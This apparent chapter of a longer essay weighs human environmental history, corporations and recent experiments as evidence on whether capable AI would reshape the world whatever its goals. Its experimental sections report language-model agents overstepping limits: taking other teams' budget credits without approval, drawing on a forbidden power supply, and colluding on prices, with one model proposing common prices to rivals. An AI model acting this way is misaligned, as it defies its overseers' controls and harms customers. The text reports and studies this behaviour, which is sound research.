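People and domesticated mammals together weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s and weigh about 1,100 million now, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Wild mammals, on land and at sea, also weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s. The paper reports that their mass has more than halved since then. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a statement from the researchers' own Weizmann Institute, gives a fall of about 70%, to 60 million tonnes.

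A 70% fall in wild mammal biomass is compatible with a fall of "more than half". The first is the central estimate, but the second is safer because today's total of 60 million tonnes is only a best estimate. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) puts wild land mammals at 20 million tonnes, with a range of 13 to 38 million, and marine mammals at 40 million, with a range of 20 to 80 million.

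Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains how researchers estimate mammal biomass. For people, they multiply the world's population by an average weight of 50 kilograms, which includes children. For livestock, they multiply United Nations counts by typical weights in each region. Wild mammals are harder to estimate because researchers have worldwide counts for only about 6% of land species. Those species account for most of the mass, and researchers use a statistical model for the rest. The estimates for 1850 are even less certain.

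Since the 1850s, the total mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%, but only about 2% of their species have died out, so a count of extinctions would miss most of the loss.

Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, multiply each species' mass by the distance it travels in a year. Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes and travel about 4 kilometres a day, or roughly 30 billion tonne-kilometres a year. The human total is about 4,000 billion, some 40 times the combined total for all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives). The estimate for wild animals could be several times too low, but even its upper bound of 700 billion is far below the human total.

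Marine animals, by contrast, still move about seven times as much mass as people do, although fishing and whaling have cut their total from 80,000 billion tonne-kilometres to 30,000 billion since 1850. This measures scale rather than harm, since a tonne of commuters on a train counts the same as a tonne of elephants spreading seeds.

The buildings, machines and other artefacts in use, together called the technosphere, weigh a trillion tonnes. Their total mass has doubled about every 20 years since 1900, growing faster than the human population. Galbraith and colleagues use estimates that researchers reconstructed from records of how much material economies extract and from assumptions about how long things last. The technosphere now amounts to about 140 tonnes per person, up from 18 a century ago, and each day it gains a net weight of nearly 20 Great Pyramids. Between the building of the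 Great Pyramid and 1900, the technosphere's growth must have averaged less than 0.1% a year.

People in 1900 had much the same brains as people in 2600 BC, but they knew more, organised themselves differently and could use more energy. Whaling shows what better methods can do when the goal stays the same. *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* (Zerbini, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports that whalers using older methods from the Brazilian shore killed between 11,000 and 33,000 humpbacks from 1830 to 1924. After modern whaling reached the island of South Georgia in 1904, whalers there caught nearly 25,000 in about 12 years.

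### Similar changes under different creeds

In 1700, nearly half of the world's land was wild, meaning that nobody lived there or used it intensively. By 2000, only a quarter was, according to figures by Ellis and colleagues that *Destructive by nature?* cites. This happened under kings, elected governments, colonial companies and communist parties, and among followers of every major religion.

Groups with different goals have sometimes changed nature in very similar ways. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, mainly to grow cotton, and one of the world's largest lakes shrank to a fraction of its size. Californian landowners had already drained Tulare Lake, once the largest freshwater lake west of the Mississippi, and also grew cotton there. The planners had quotas to meet and the landowners wanted profits, but both groups killed fish as a side effect.

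The losses began before industry or markets existed. Hunters with stone tools probably helped wipe out the mammoths. Our World in Data reports an estimate that wild mammal biomass has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people who quote such comparisons have largely ignored the uncertainty in the early figures.

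The growth of the technosphere also seems to have depended little on who was in charge. Its growth rate has been fairly steady since 1900, through two world wars and the rise and fall of Soviet communism, although the data before 1970 are less reliable. Galbraith and colleagues attribute the growth partly to machines and roads that make it easier to build more of both. They stress that this does not make the technosphere autonomous, because people still have to build it and could decide to build less.

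Human societies, however, are a poor test of whether capable agents reshape the world whatever their values, because all people need food, water and warmth. Farms and pasture cover nearly half of habitable land, far more than towns do, so the need for food explains much of what people have done to the land. Soviet and Californian irrigation looked alike partly because both societies needed cotton for clothes. A machine that calculated digits of pi might use the same land, but it would not need to grow cotton there.

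Societies also copy one another. The Soviet Union modelled its steelworks at Magnitogorsk on one in Gary, Indiana. If twenty countries adopt the steam engine because one of them invented it, that is closer to one observation than to twenty. Societies compete as well. A country that chose not to industrialise risked conquest by one that did, and peoples who used their land lightly often lost it to peoples who used it more heavily. The values that prevail today are therefore not a representative sample of the values people have held. This makes the record weaker evidence about what agents with different values would choose, but better evidence for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that competition can lead societies to outcomes few of their members wanted.

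Values even affect the totals. Livestock and pets make up 59% of the mass of all mammals, and people 36%. Cattle alone outweigh humanity, largely because people like beef and milk. A vegan species as numerous and skilful as ours would have produced very different figures, though it would still have cleared much land for crops.

### When people changed course

People have sometimes stopped doing the damage. Zerbini and colleagues estimate that the humpback whales of the western South Atlantic fell from nearly 27,000 in 1830 to about 450 in the mid-1950s. Humpbacks gained legal protection in the mid-1960s, and the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling followed in the mid-1980s. The population has since recovered to about 93% of its original size (range 73% to 100%).

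These numbers come from a model that combines catch records, adjusted for whales that were struck but lost, with ship surveys that estimated about 14,300 whales in 2008 and 20,400 in 2012. An earlier assessment, which used a less complete catch history and an aerial survey that probably missed whales, put the recovery at only about 30% by the mid-2000s. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the fact that the population has recovered.

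Protection worked only when whalers respected it. According to *Alternative method for assessment of southwestern Atlantic humpback whale population status*, Soviet catches in the late 1960s and early 1970s helped keep humpbacks in the southwestern Atlantic scarce. The Soviet fleets had output targets rather than shareholders, but they still hunted the whales.

Other populations have done less well. *Historical reconstruction of the population dynamics of southern right whales* puts the southwestern Atlantic population at about 4,700, less than 9% of its original size, even though right whales have been legally protected since 1935. In the North Pacific, the humpback population doubled between 2002 and 2012, but *Bellwethers of change* finds that it had fallen by 20% by 2021, apparently because a severe marine heatwave reduced the whales' food. The total mass of marine mammals is still only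 about 30% of what it was in 1850.

Changed values probably explain only part of the whaling moratorium. By the 1980s, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in most of its uses, and so few large whales remained that hunting them was barely profitable.

To protect the ozone layer, people changed their methods while keeping the same goals. Refrigerators and spray cans used to release chlorine compounds that destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased these compounds out, and people kept using refrigerators, now with other coolants.

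NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, reports that the Antarctic ozone hole averaged 9.6 million square miles in the 2026 season. It was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in decades. WMO (2026), the World Meteorological Organization, puts that year's greatest shortfall of ozone at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Because of the weather, any single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, which NOAA expects later this century.

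The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is less reassuring about how AI would treat the environment than about how people would. Ultraviolet light damages human skin and eyes as well as crops, so every government had a selfish reason to sign. An AI that didn't eat crops and couldn't be hurt by ultraviolet light would not share that reason.

Forests can return too. Forest covered about three-quarters of Costa Rica in the 1940s. By the 1980s that had fallen to between a fifth and two-fifths, depending on how surveyors defined forest, and it is now above half. A 1996 law banned most clearing and began paying landowners to keep their trees, partly from a fuel tax. But low beef prices had already led many ranchers to abandon pasture, and Costa Rica may be moving some of the clearing abroad by importing more of its food.

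These cases show that a species as capable as ours can stop destroying what lies in its way, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Whale oil and the chlorine compounds had substitutes, and the harm was slow enough for people to notice and argue about it. Even so, humpback protection came after the western South Atlantic population had dropped below 2% of its original size. A much faster agent might have killed the rest before anyone objected.

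### States that simplify what they govern

A state resembles an artificial agent more closely than a species does, because it can adopt an explicit goal, collect information about millions of people and act on it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that states simplify societies to steer them. Officials struggle to tax a village where people have no surnames, fields have no fixed owners and every market has its own measures. States therefore imposed surnames, land registers and standard weights, which made society what Scott calls "legible".

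One of his main examples is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Officials who wanted a steady income from timber replaced mixed woods with rows of same-aged Norway spruce, which were easier to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well, but in many places the second grew much worse, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and the variety of plants and animals that had kept the soil fertile.

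States with quite different aims have forced people to move. Julius Nyerere's socialist government in Tanzania wanted scattered farmers to have schools, clinics and clean water. In the 1970s it moved at least five million of them into planned villages, often by force, and many ended up far from the fields they knew how to farm.

Foresters, tax collectors and socialist reformers all found a simpler society useful, which gives the same-change reading some support. But Scott does not think legibility always leads to disaster. In his account, the worst schemes also needed rulers with too much faith in scientific planning, a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist. Denmark keeps excellent records of its citizens, and few Danes think this has led to disaster.

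A superintelligence might also have less need to simplify. Foresters planted spruce in rows partly because no official could keep track of every tree in a mixed wood. A system that could track every tree might leave the wood mixed and fell trees one at a time. Villagers might keep their crooked lanes and local customs, while whoever ran the system knew everything that happened there. The visible changes would then be smaller than those Scott describes, but the villagers might have even less power to resist.

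### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Corporations also pool what many people know, and they pursue goals that their employees need not share. Some writers conclude that superintelligences already exist and that people have either learned to live with them or failed to. Yudkowsky rejects the comparison. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts that a company can far outperform any individual at work that can be divided among many people, such as designing an airliner. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it could probably have played only a little better than its best player. Hiring more people also doesn't make any of them think faster.

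Outsiders can also often tell when a company is making a mistake. Arbital notes that a company's share price commonly rises when it dismisses a chief executive or drops a policy that investors had long thought was wrong. A company is therefore not efficient relative to its observers, whereas a superintelligence would be.

The people inside a company also restrain it. Even a tobacco company's employees would balk at killing everyone, themselves included, to meet the company's goals. A manager who had a rival's chief executive killed would bear much of the risk personally, while the company would get most of the benefit. Companies also face governments, competitors and customers who are at least as clever as their own staff.

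Christiano finds the comparison useful despite these differences. He thinks people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human, though he considers neither picture very good. An organisation can have goals that diverge from what people want, and he expects many ways of correcting this in AI to work for organisations too, and vice versa. He agrees that the problem is much more important for AI.

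They disagree mostly about what the comparison is for. Companies are a poor guide to how much a superintelligence could do, but a better guide to how an agent behaves when its stated goal conflicts with its survival. The evidence on that is mixed. The American charity behind the March of Dimes began in 1938 to defeat polio. After a vaccine had mostly done that, the charity took up birth defects in 1958 instead of closing. It survived by changing its goal, which fits the tendency toward self-preservation on Bostrom's list but contradicts the tendency to keep one's goals. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation with about $8 billion to give away, spent all of it and closed in 2020, as its founder had intended. Arbital likewise finds that companies sometimes pursue the usual instrumental goals, but not without limit.

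Central banks are an encouraging case because they have narrow goals and great power over an economy, yet mostly keep within the law. They do so partly because their staff would refuse some orders and report others. That safeguard would disappear if obedient AI systems replaced those staff.

### How much one case can support

The human record shows that damage on this scale does not require malice. Whalers wanted oil and farmers wanted food, and few of them wanted to reduce the mass of wild mammals by more than half. A single case can show that such damage is possible, but not how often it would happen.

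Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating probabilities from very few trials. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no trials, the rule gives 1/2. Counting humanity as one success in one trial, it gives 2/3. Even that modest increase depends on treating people and superintelligences as examples of the same kind of thing, which is much of what is in dispute.

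AI systems could differ from people in ways that make them less destructive or more so. Evolution gave all people similar appetites, whereas developers could in principle give their systems goals that require few resources. But people depend on living things for food and air, which has given them a reason to stop some of the damage they do to nature, and a machine might have no such need.

Whether the change was bad depends on who is judging. Around 1800, about two in five children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Much of this improvement relied on the same farms, factories and power stations that displaced wild animals. People who use the record as a warning about AI usually imagine themselves in the animals' place. A superintelligence might put them there, but people train AI systems and can try to influence their goals, whereas the animals had no part in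 deciding what humans would want.

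## Experiments that vary the goal or the setting

Researchers can rerun an AI system with a different goal, but they can't rerun the industrial revolution with people who don't need food. Experiments could therefore, in principle, separate the effects of values from the effects of capability better than history can. The ideal experiment would place many copies of one very capable system in identical towns, one copy per town, and give each a different final goal, such as curing malaria, writing sonnets or keeping a moor exactly as it is. After some years, the researchers would compare what happened to the residents and the land. A few copies would need goals that extra resources can't help with, to check whether the others gathered resources because they were useful or merely out of habit.

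No experiment comes close to fully controlling the goal of a highly capable AI. Designers can specify exactly what a simple learning program maximises, but such programs can do very little. Language models are far more capable, but researchers usually change their goals through instructions, which don't remove the inclinations the models acquired in training.

### One model, ten values

The nearest approach so far, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulates a community of 25 agents that all run on the same language model, GPT-4o. Every day, each agent chooses one of three factories to work in. The workers at a factory share its output equally, and an agent that can't cover its daily needs of about one unit dies. Together the factories can produce at most 25 units a day, and only if they have plenty of workers, so food is always short. Agents can also send messages,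 give resources away, attack one another and raise new residents.

Zhang and colleagues changed the agents' instructions to strengthen or remove one value at a time, from a list of ten that psychologists use to describe people. When they removed benevolence or security, the population soon collapsed. Emphasizing power or stimulation kept the population small. Changing the weight on conformity made almost no difference, and removing tradition caused a brief boom. Some effects appeared abruptly as more agents were given the changed instructions. For benevolence, this happened when about a quarter of the agents lacked it, while emphasizing power had its sharpest effect when about three-quarters of the agents had that instruction.

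The model and the factories were the same each time, but whether the community survived depended on the agents' values. That counts against the idea that AI would bring the same changes whatever its values, at least for groups of agents that are about equally strong. The differences are more striking because all the agents needed food, which should have made the communities more alike. But an agent told not to care about others may just be playing a selfish character, and it can attack its neighbours only because the designers included attacks as an option. The ten values are also all human ones, a tiny sample of the goals a machine could have.

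### Resources nobody asked for

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) looked directly for the behaviour that Bostrom's thesis predicts. In *Instrumental Choices*, they gave ten language models seven office tasks, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running although its team is short of money. It can scale the service down and ask for a bigger budget, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

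The models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Some models got around controls that people had put in place, in tasks where the shortcut required it.

The differences between the versions are more informative than the average:

| Version of the task | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
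|---|---|
| Forbidden, but the approved route works | 2% |
| Forbidden, and the approved route is blocked | 18% |
| Allowed and useful | 8% |
| Allowed but useless | Under 1% |

Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. They seem to have taken resources mainly because the task required them, rather than from a general tendency to acquire them. Even then, models differed. When the approved route to more money was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

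Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases, so the tendency varied greatly between tasks. But each task had its own shortcut as well as its own goal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that such evidence does not establish convergence across final goals. The tasks were also short, with no live users and no lasting consequences.

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four agents drew power from a shared battery. Once it was empty, all four turned to a forbidden electricity supply in the same round and kept using it. But their instructions had told them that survival mattered, so the experiment is poor evidence about agents with other goals.

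### How simple programs learn to keep prices high

Pricing experiments measure an effect on other people more directly, because customers pay the prices that the sellers' programs set. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two learning programs sell similar products in a simulated market. Each program's only goal was its own profit. The programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate.

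If each unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47. At that price, neither seller could earn more that day by changing its own price alone. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92.

The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table of scores for the 15 prices it can charge, with a separate set of scores for every pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each sale, the program updates one of them:

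new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later profits. High prices can then emerge as follows:

1. At first the programs choose prices at random, so they try every price in many situations.
2. A program that undercuts its rival makes a good profit that day. If the rival then cuts its own price, the poor profits that follow pull down the score for undercutting.
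3. When both prices are low, raising them leads to better profits later, so higher prices gain in score.
4. The random choices become rarer, and the programs settle into charging high prices and answering any cut with a cut.

Suppose each seller earns $10 a day at high prices. A seller that undercuts the other earns $14 that day, but then both earn only $5 a day for two days until prices recover. Over the three days, the seller that undercut earns $24 instead of $30. Undercutting would be profitable only for a seller with a δ below about 0.52, for which the extra $4 today would outweigh the discounted losses of $5 on each of the next two days.

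Calvano and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. With their main settings, the programs gained on average 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competitive sellers. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. The share of the extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, but prices stayed well above the competitive level.

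When δ was only 0.35, that share dropped to 16%, not much more than the 12% that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the menu. Programs with no memory, which couldn't respond to a rival's last price, also priced almost competitively. To keep prices high, the programs therefore need patience and some memory as well as the profit goal.

A program rewarded for units sold would charge the lowest price on the menu, so the high prices would disappear. But owners with very different final goals may all want profit, as in the example of the bicycle shop, and their customers would pay the same high prices. This is a real form of convergence, although it covers only owners who tell their programs to maximise profit, which an owner who wanted everyone to have cheap medicine would not do.

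The main weakness of the experiment is how long the programs took to learn. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed about 850,000 periods on average, which is almost a century for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in the same kind of market, told it to maximise long-run profit and let it set prices for 300 periods. They tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that undercutting a rival usually sells more. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the first, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

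Each agent left notes for itself from one period to the next, so Fish and colleagues could test why it kept its price high. They returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much. Fear of a price war, or at least text expressing it, was therefore one cause of the high prices. The general result also held with the much more capable GPT-5.2.

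Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, came closer to varying the goal. They told some agents to maximise profit over a long period and others to consider only the short term. Their agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and prices ended up above the competitive level by these amounts:

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
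| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Changing only the time horizon removed the effect, as it mostly did with the simple programs. A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed, so an imbalance in ability doesn't necessarily protect customers.

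The same goal can also lead to different prices if the agents get their information in another form. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language models that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price each period kept prices high. Models that saw only a summary of past results, and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price. Most of the simpler learning programs also moved towards the competitive price, so Calvano and colleagues' result depends on the market and the type of program. A regulator who read only a pricing agent's instructions could miss what determines its prices.

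*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker effect in a replication with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instructions that had produced the highest prices in the original experiment, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly price in only about 5%. With the other instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. Garra then tested some remedies. Warning the agents in their instructions lowered prices only partly. Subtracting expected legal damages from their profits worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that chose its prices at random lowered prices the most.

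Sellers can also limit competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several goods divided the markets among themselves. When agents can send messages, they may collude openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the firm Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked.

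Knowing that a pricing program seeks profit isn't enough to tell whether it will help or harm customers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports simulations in which learning programs choose both prices and advertising. When customers can compare products with no time or effort, the programs raise prices about 60% of the way from the competitive level to the fully collusive one. When comparing products takes enough time or effort, programs with the same goal charge less than competitive sellers would, and customers are better off.

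### Conventions and markets among models

Some effects appear only when many agents interact. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a naming game. Two agents at a time pick a name from a list, and both gain if they pick the same one. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds. The whole group comes to use one name, although nobody announces a rule. The group can also favour a particular name even if individual agents have no preference for it, because a slight imbalance in the early rounds affects the choices that follow.

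Critics objected that the models might be reproducing the known result from descriptions of such games in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the finding but accepts that more work is needed. A bigger limitation for the value-independence claim is that every agent has a reason to match the others. An agent that gained by choosing a different name from its partner would have no reason to follow the convention. The experiment does show that testing one agent alone can miss a bias in the group.

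Experiments with simulated and small real markets suggest that an AI agent's capability can matter more than its instructions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Project Deal, in which Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell real goods for 69 employees over a week. The models closed 186 deals. Employees with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker ones didn't notice the disadvantage. In a more controlled follow-up, Project Swap, the choice of model affected negotiation outcomes more than the instructions did.

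This seems to contradict what Zhang and colleagues found, probably because the two kinds of instruction differ. Nearly everyone who sends an agent to bargain wants a good deal, so their instructions mostly change its manner, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed what the agents cared about. It is also hard to attribute differences between models to capability alone, because a newer model was trained differently and may have different inclinations. *Guardrails Between Agents* mentions another Anthropic experiment in which the outcome of conflicts between agents depended strongly on the generation of Claude.

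### Do more capable models pursue steadier goals?

A system can reshape the world in pursuit of its values only if it pursues them fairly consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they fail. They generally had a model attempt the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have the same total error, but only the first model behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong target.

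Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall and were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were often less consistent than those of smaller models, though this trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

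The study supports this for tasks with a known right answer and no incentive to pursue anything else. It provides less evidence about systems whose training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent errors would come to dominate in such cases as models improve. Inconsistency can also be partly corrected. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to a quarter, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as digging up a field. Software is easier to correct because a system can test its work as it goes. That may help explain how AI could translate a 500,000-line program, a job with far more steps than any question in the study.

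By contrast, *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the more capable a model was, the better a single utility function could account for its stated choices across many scenarios. The two findings are compatible, since a chess player may always prefer to win and still blunder in a long game. Stated preferences are also easier to keep consistent than actions, because a model can say it prefers an outcome without having to bring it about. If capable models have clear preferences but pursue them erratically over long tasks, their effects could still be large, but would be less likely to follow the orderly pattern of gathering resources that Bostrom describes.

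### Which effects outlast a change of goal

In most of these experiments, an effect disappeared when the behavior behind it no longer benefited the agent. Office agents ignored a useless shortcut, short-sighted sellers competed, and patient sellers lowered their prices once damages reduced their profits. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since a means should appeal to an agent only while it helps. But these results also mean that resource-gathering depends on details that people can often change, such as whether an agent has an approved way to report that it is stuck.

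Stronger bargaining agents kept their advantage when their instructions changed. But none of these experiments found an effect on other people that stayed the same across very different final goals, and hardly any looked for one. The evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the same-change reading for very capable systems. For current agents, it suggests that values and settings both make a large difference.

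Even a better test on this scale would provide little evidence about a whole society. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) observes that existing simulations mostly cover short-term coordination or exchange between two parties. They seldom run long enough for authority or a division of labour to develop, let alone for voters to change a law or workers to learn a new trade. Such responses could undo an effect that looks stable in a simulation. Garra had to add a third seller by hand, whereas in a real market high prices may attract one.

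Small simulations could also make capable agents look less dangerous than they are. A pricing program can't buy its rival or lobby for weaker competition law, because it controls only a price. A superintelligence with the same goal could look for options the simulation's designers never thought of.

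## Fields where machines already outperform people

Simulations leave out most of the ways people might respond to a capable machine, but people in a few fields have already had to respond to one. Programs overtook the best chess players in the late 1990s and the best Go players in 2016. In 2026, AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics faster than mathematicians could understand the solutions.

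A Go program is designed to win the game it is playing, not to acquire land or money. So if professional Go changed after 2016, the program's values did not cause the change. Fields like Go can therefore provide a test of the response reading, in which the change comes from people's reactions, whatever the systems pursue.

### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. Within about two years, professional players could study at home with free programs that were stronger than any human.

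To measure what the professionals learned, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, took 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game and compared every move with the choice of KataGo, another superhuman program:

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

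If KataGo gives Black a 54% chance of winning after its own choice and 51% after the player's, the player's move scores 97%.

The quality of human Go moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Most moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. They then improved by 1.1 points, nearly closing the gap.

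An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Against an opponent who had learned nothing, 30 such improvements would raise the chance of winning from 50% to roughly 68%. But the opponents had learned too, so the average professional still won half the time.

Professionals seem to have learned something more general than a list of the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved as well. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also replied better to moves that KataGo would not have chosen. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, suggests that seeing a program's reasoning helped them.

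One weakness is that moves are scored against KataGo's, so a player who adopts the style of Go programs will score better. That matters less than it might, because KataGo beats every human and moves like its own win games. There was also no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, though it is hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change after 66 flat years.

It is harder to say whether openings became more alike. After 2016, games departed from known sequences earlier, which suggests more variety. But this measure counts two games as different even if the players build the same patterns in a different order. Professionals everywhere also adopted some of the moves the programs often played, such as an early invasion of the corner that teachers had long discouraged. Exact sequences may therefore have become more varied while style became more uniform, though Shin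 and colleagues leave the question of style open.

Professional Go survived after machines surpassed the best human players. Lee said after the match that it had made him question human creativity and realise he had to study more. He retired in 2019, explaining that even the best human player would now rank below an opponent nobody could beat. But he was 36, past the age at which most top players peak, and younger professionals kept playing. Organisers continued to hold tournaments for humans and began to police them for AI use. In 2020, the Korean association gave a 13-year-old professional a one-year suspension for using AI in an online match.

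### When an engine decides what counts as a mistake

Chess players have had to adjust to stronger machines since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Today's chess programs, known as engines, are far stronger than Deep Blue, and anyone can run one on a phone. They score a position in pawns, so +1 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn.

The usual measure of human error in chess is the average loss per move. If White would be 0.5 pawns ahead after the engine's best move but is only 0.2 ahead after the move she plays, she has lost 0.3 pawns. If she loses 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 2.1 pawns over five moves, her average loss is 0.5. An opponent who loses 0.5 pawns on every move has the same average without ever making a mistake as bad as her last one.

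Chess broadcasts now show the engine's score beside the board, and websites label moves as inaccuracies or blunders. Spectators can see at once when a grandmaster has missed the best move, even if they could never have found it themselves.

These labels are not fully objective. An engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-rated move a mistake. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) avoids this problem by studying only chess positions with at most six pieces, all of which computers have solved by working backwards from finished games. The paper counts a move as a blunder only if it turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

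For example, suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, and Black has only a king, on e8. White is to move and has four legal moves. Stepping sideways to d6 or f6 wins, because the king can then escort the pawn to the far end of the board. Stepping back to d5 or f5 is a blunder, because it lets Black block the pawn and draw. A player who moved at random would therefore blunder half the time. Anderson and colleagues call this fraction, here 0.5, the blunder potential of the position.

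They analysed 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 from top tournaments. A simple formula roughly fits how often people blundered:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here β is the blunder potential, and c is how many times more likely a player is to pick a given sound move than a given blunder. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. In the position above, the formula predicts that amateurs would blunder about 6% of the time and tournament players about 1%. If nine in ten moves were blunders, the predicted rates would be 38% and 8%.

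Anderson and colleagues found that the difficulty of a chess position predicted blunders better than the player's rating or the time left. Half the decisions in their test were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on ratings were right 55% of the time, those based on time left 53%, and those based on difficulty 75%. Adding ratings and time to difficulty brought no further improvement, even though the ratings covered a wide range and a player rated 1800 will nearly always beat one rated 1200. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

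Skill looked more important when players faced the same position, where ratings alone gave 62% accuracy. The results come from simple endgames, and the amateurs had only three minutes for a whole game, so skill might matter more or less in slower games or crowded positions. Still, anyone who judges players by their average loss should allow for how dangerous their positions were.

### What an engine's score leaves out

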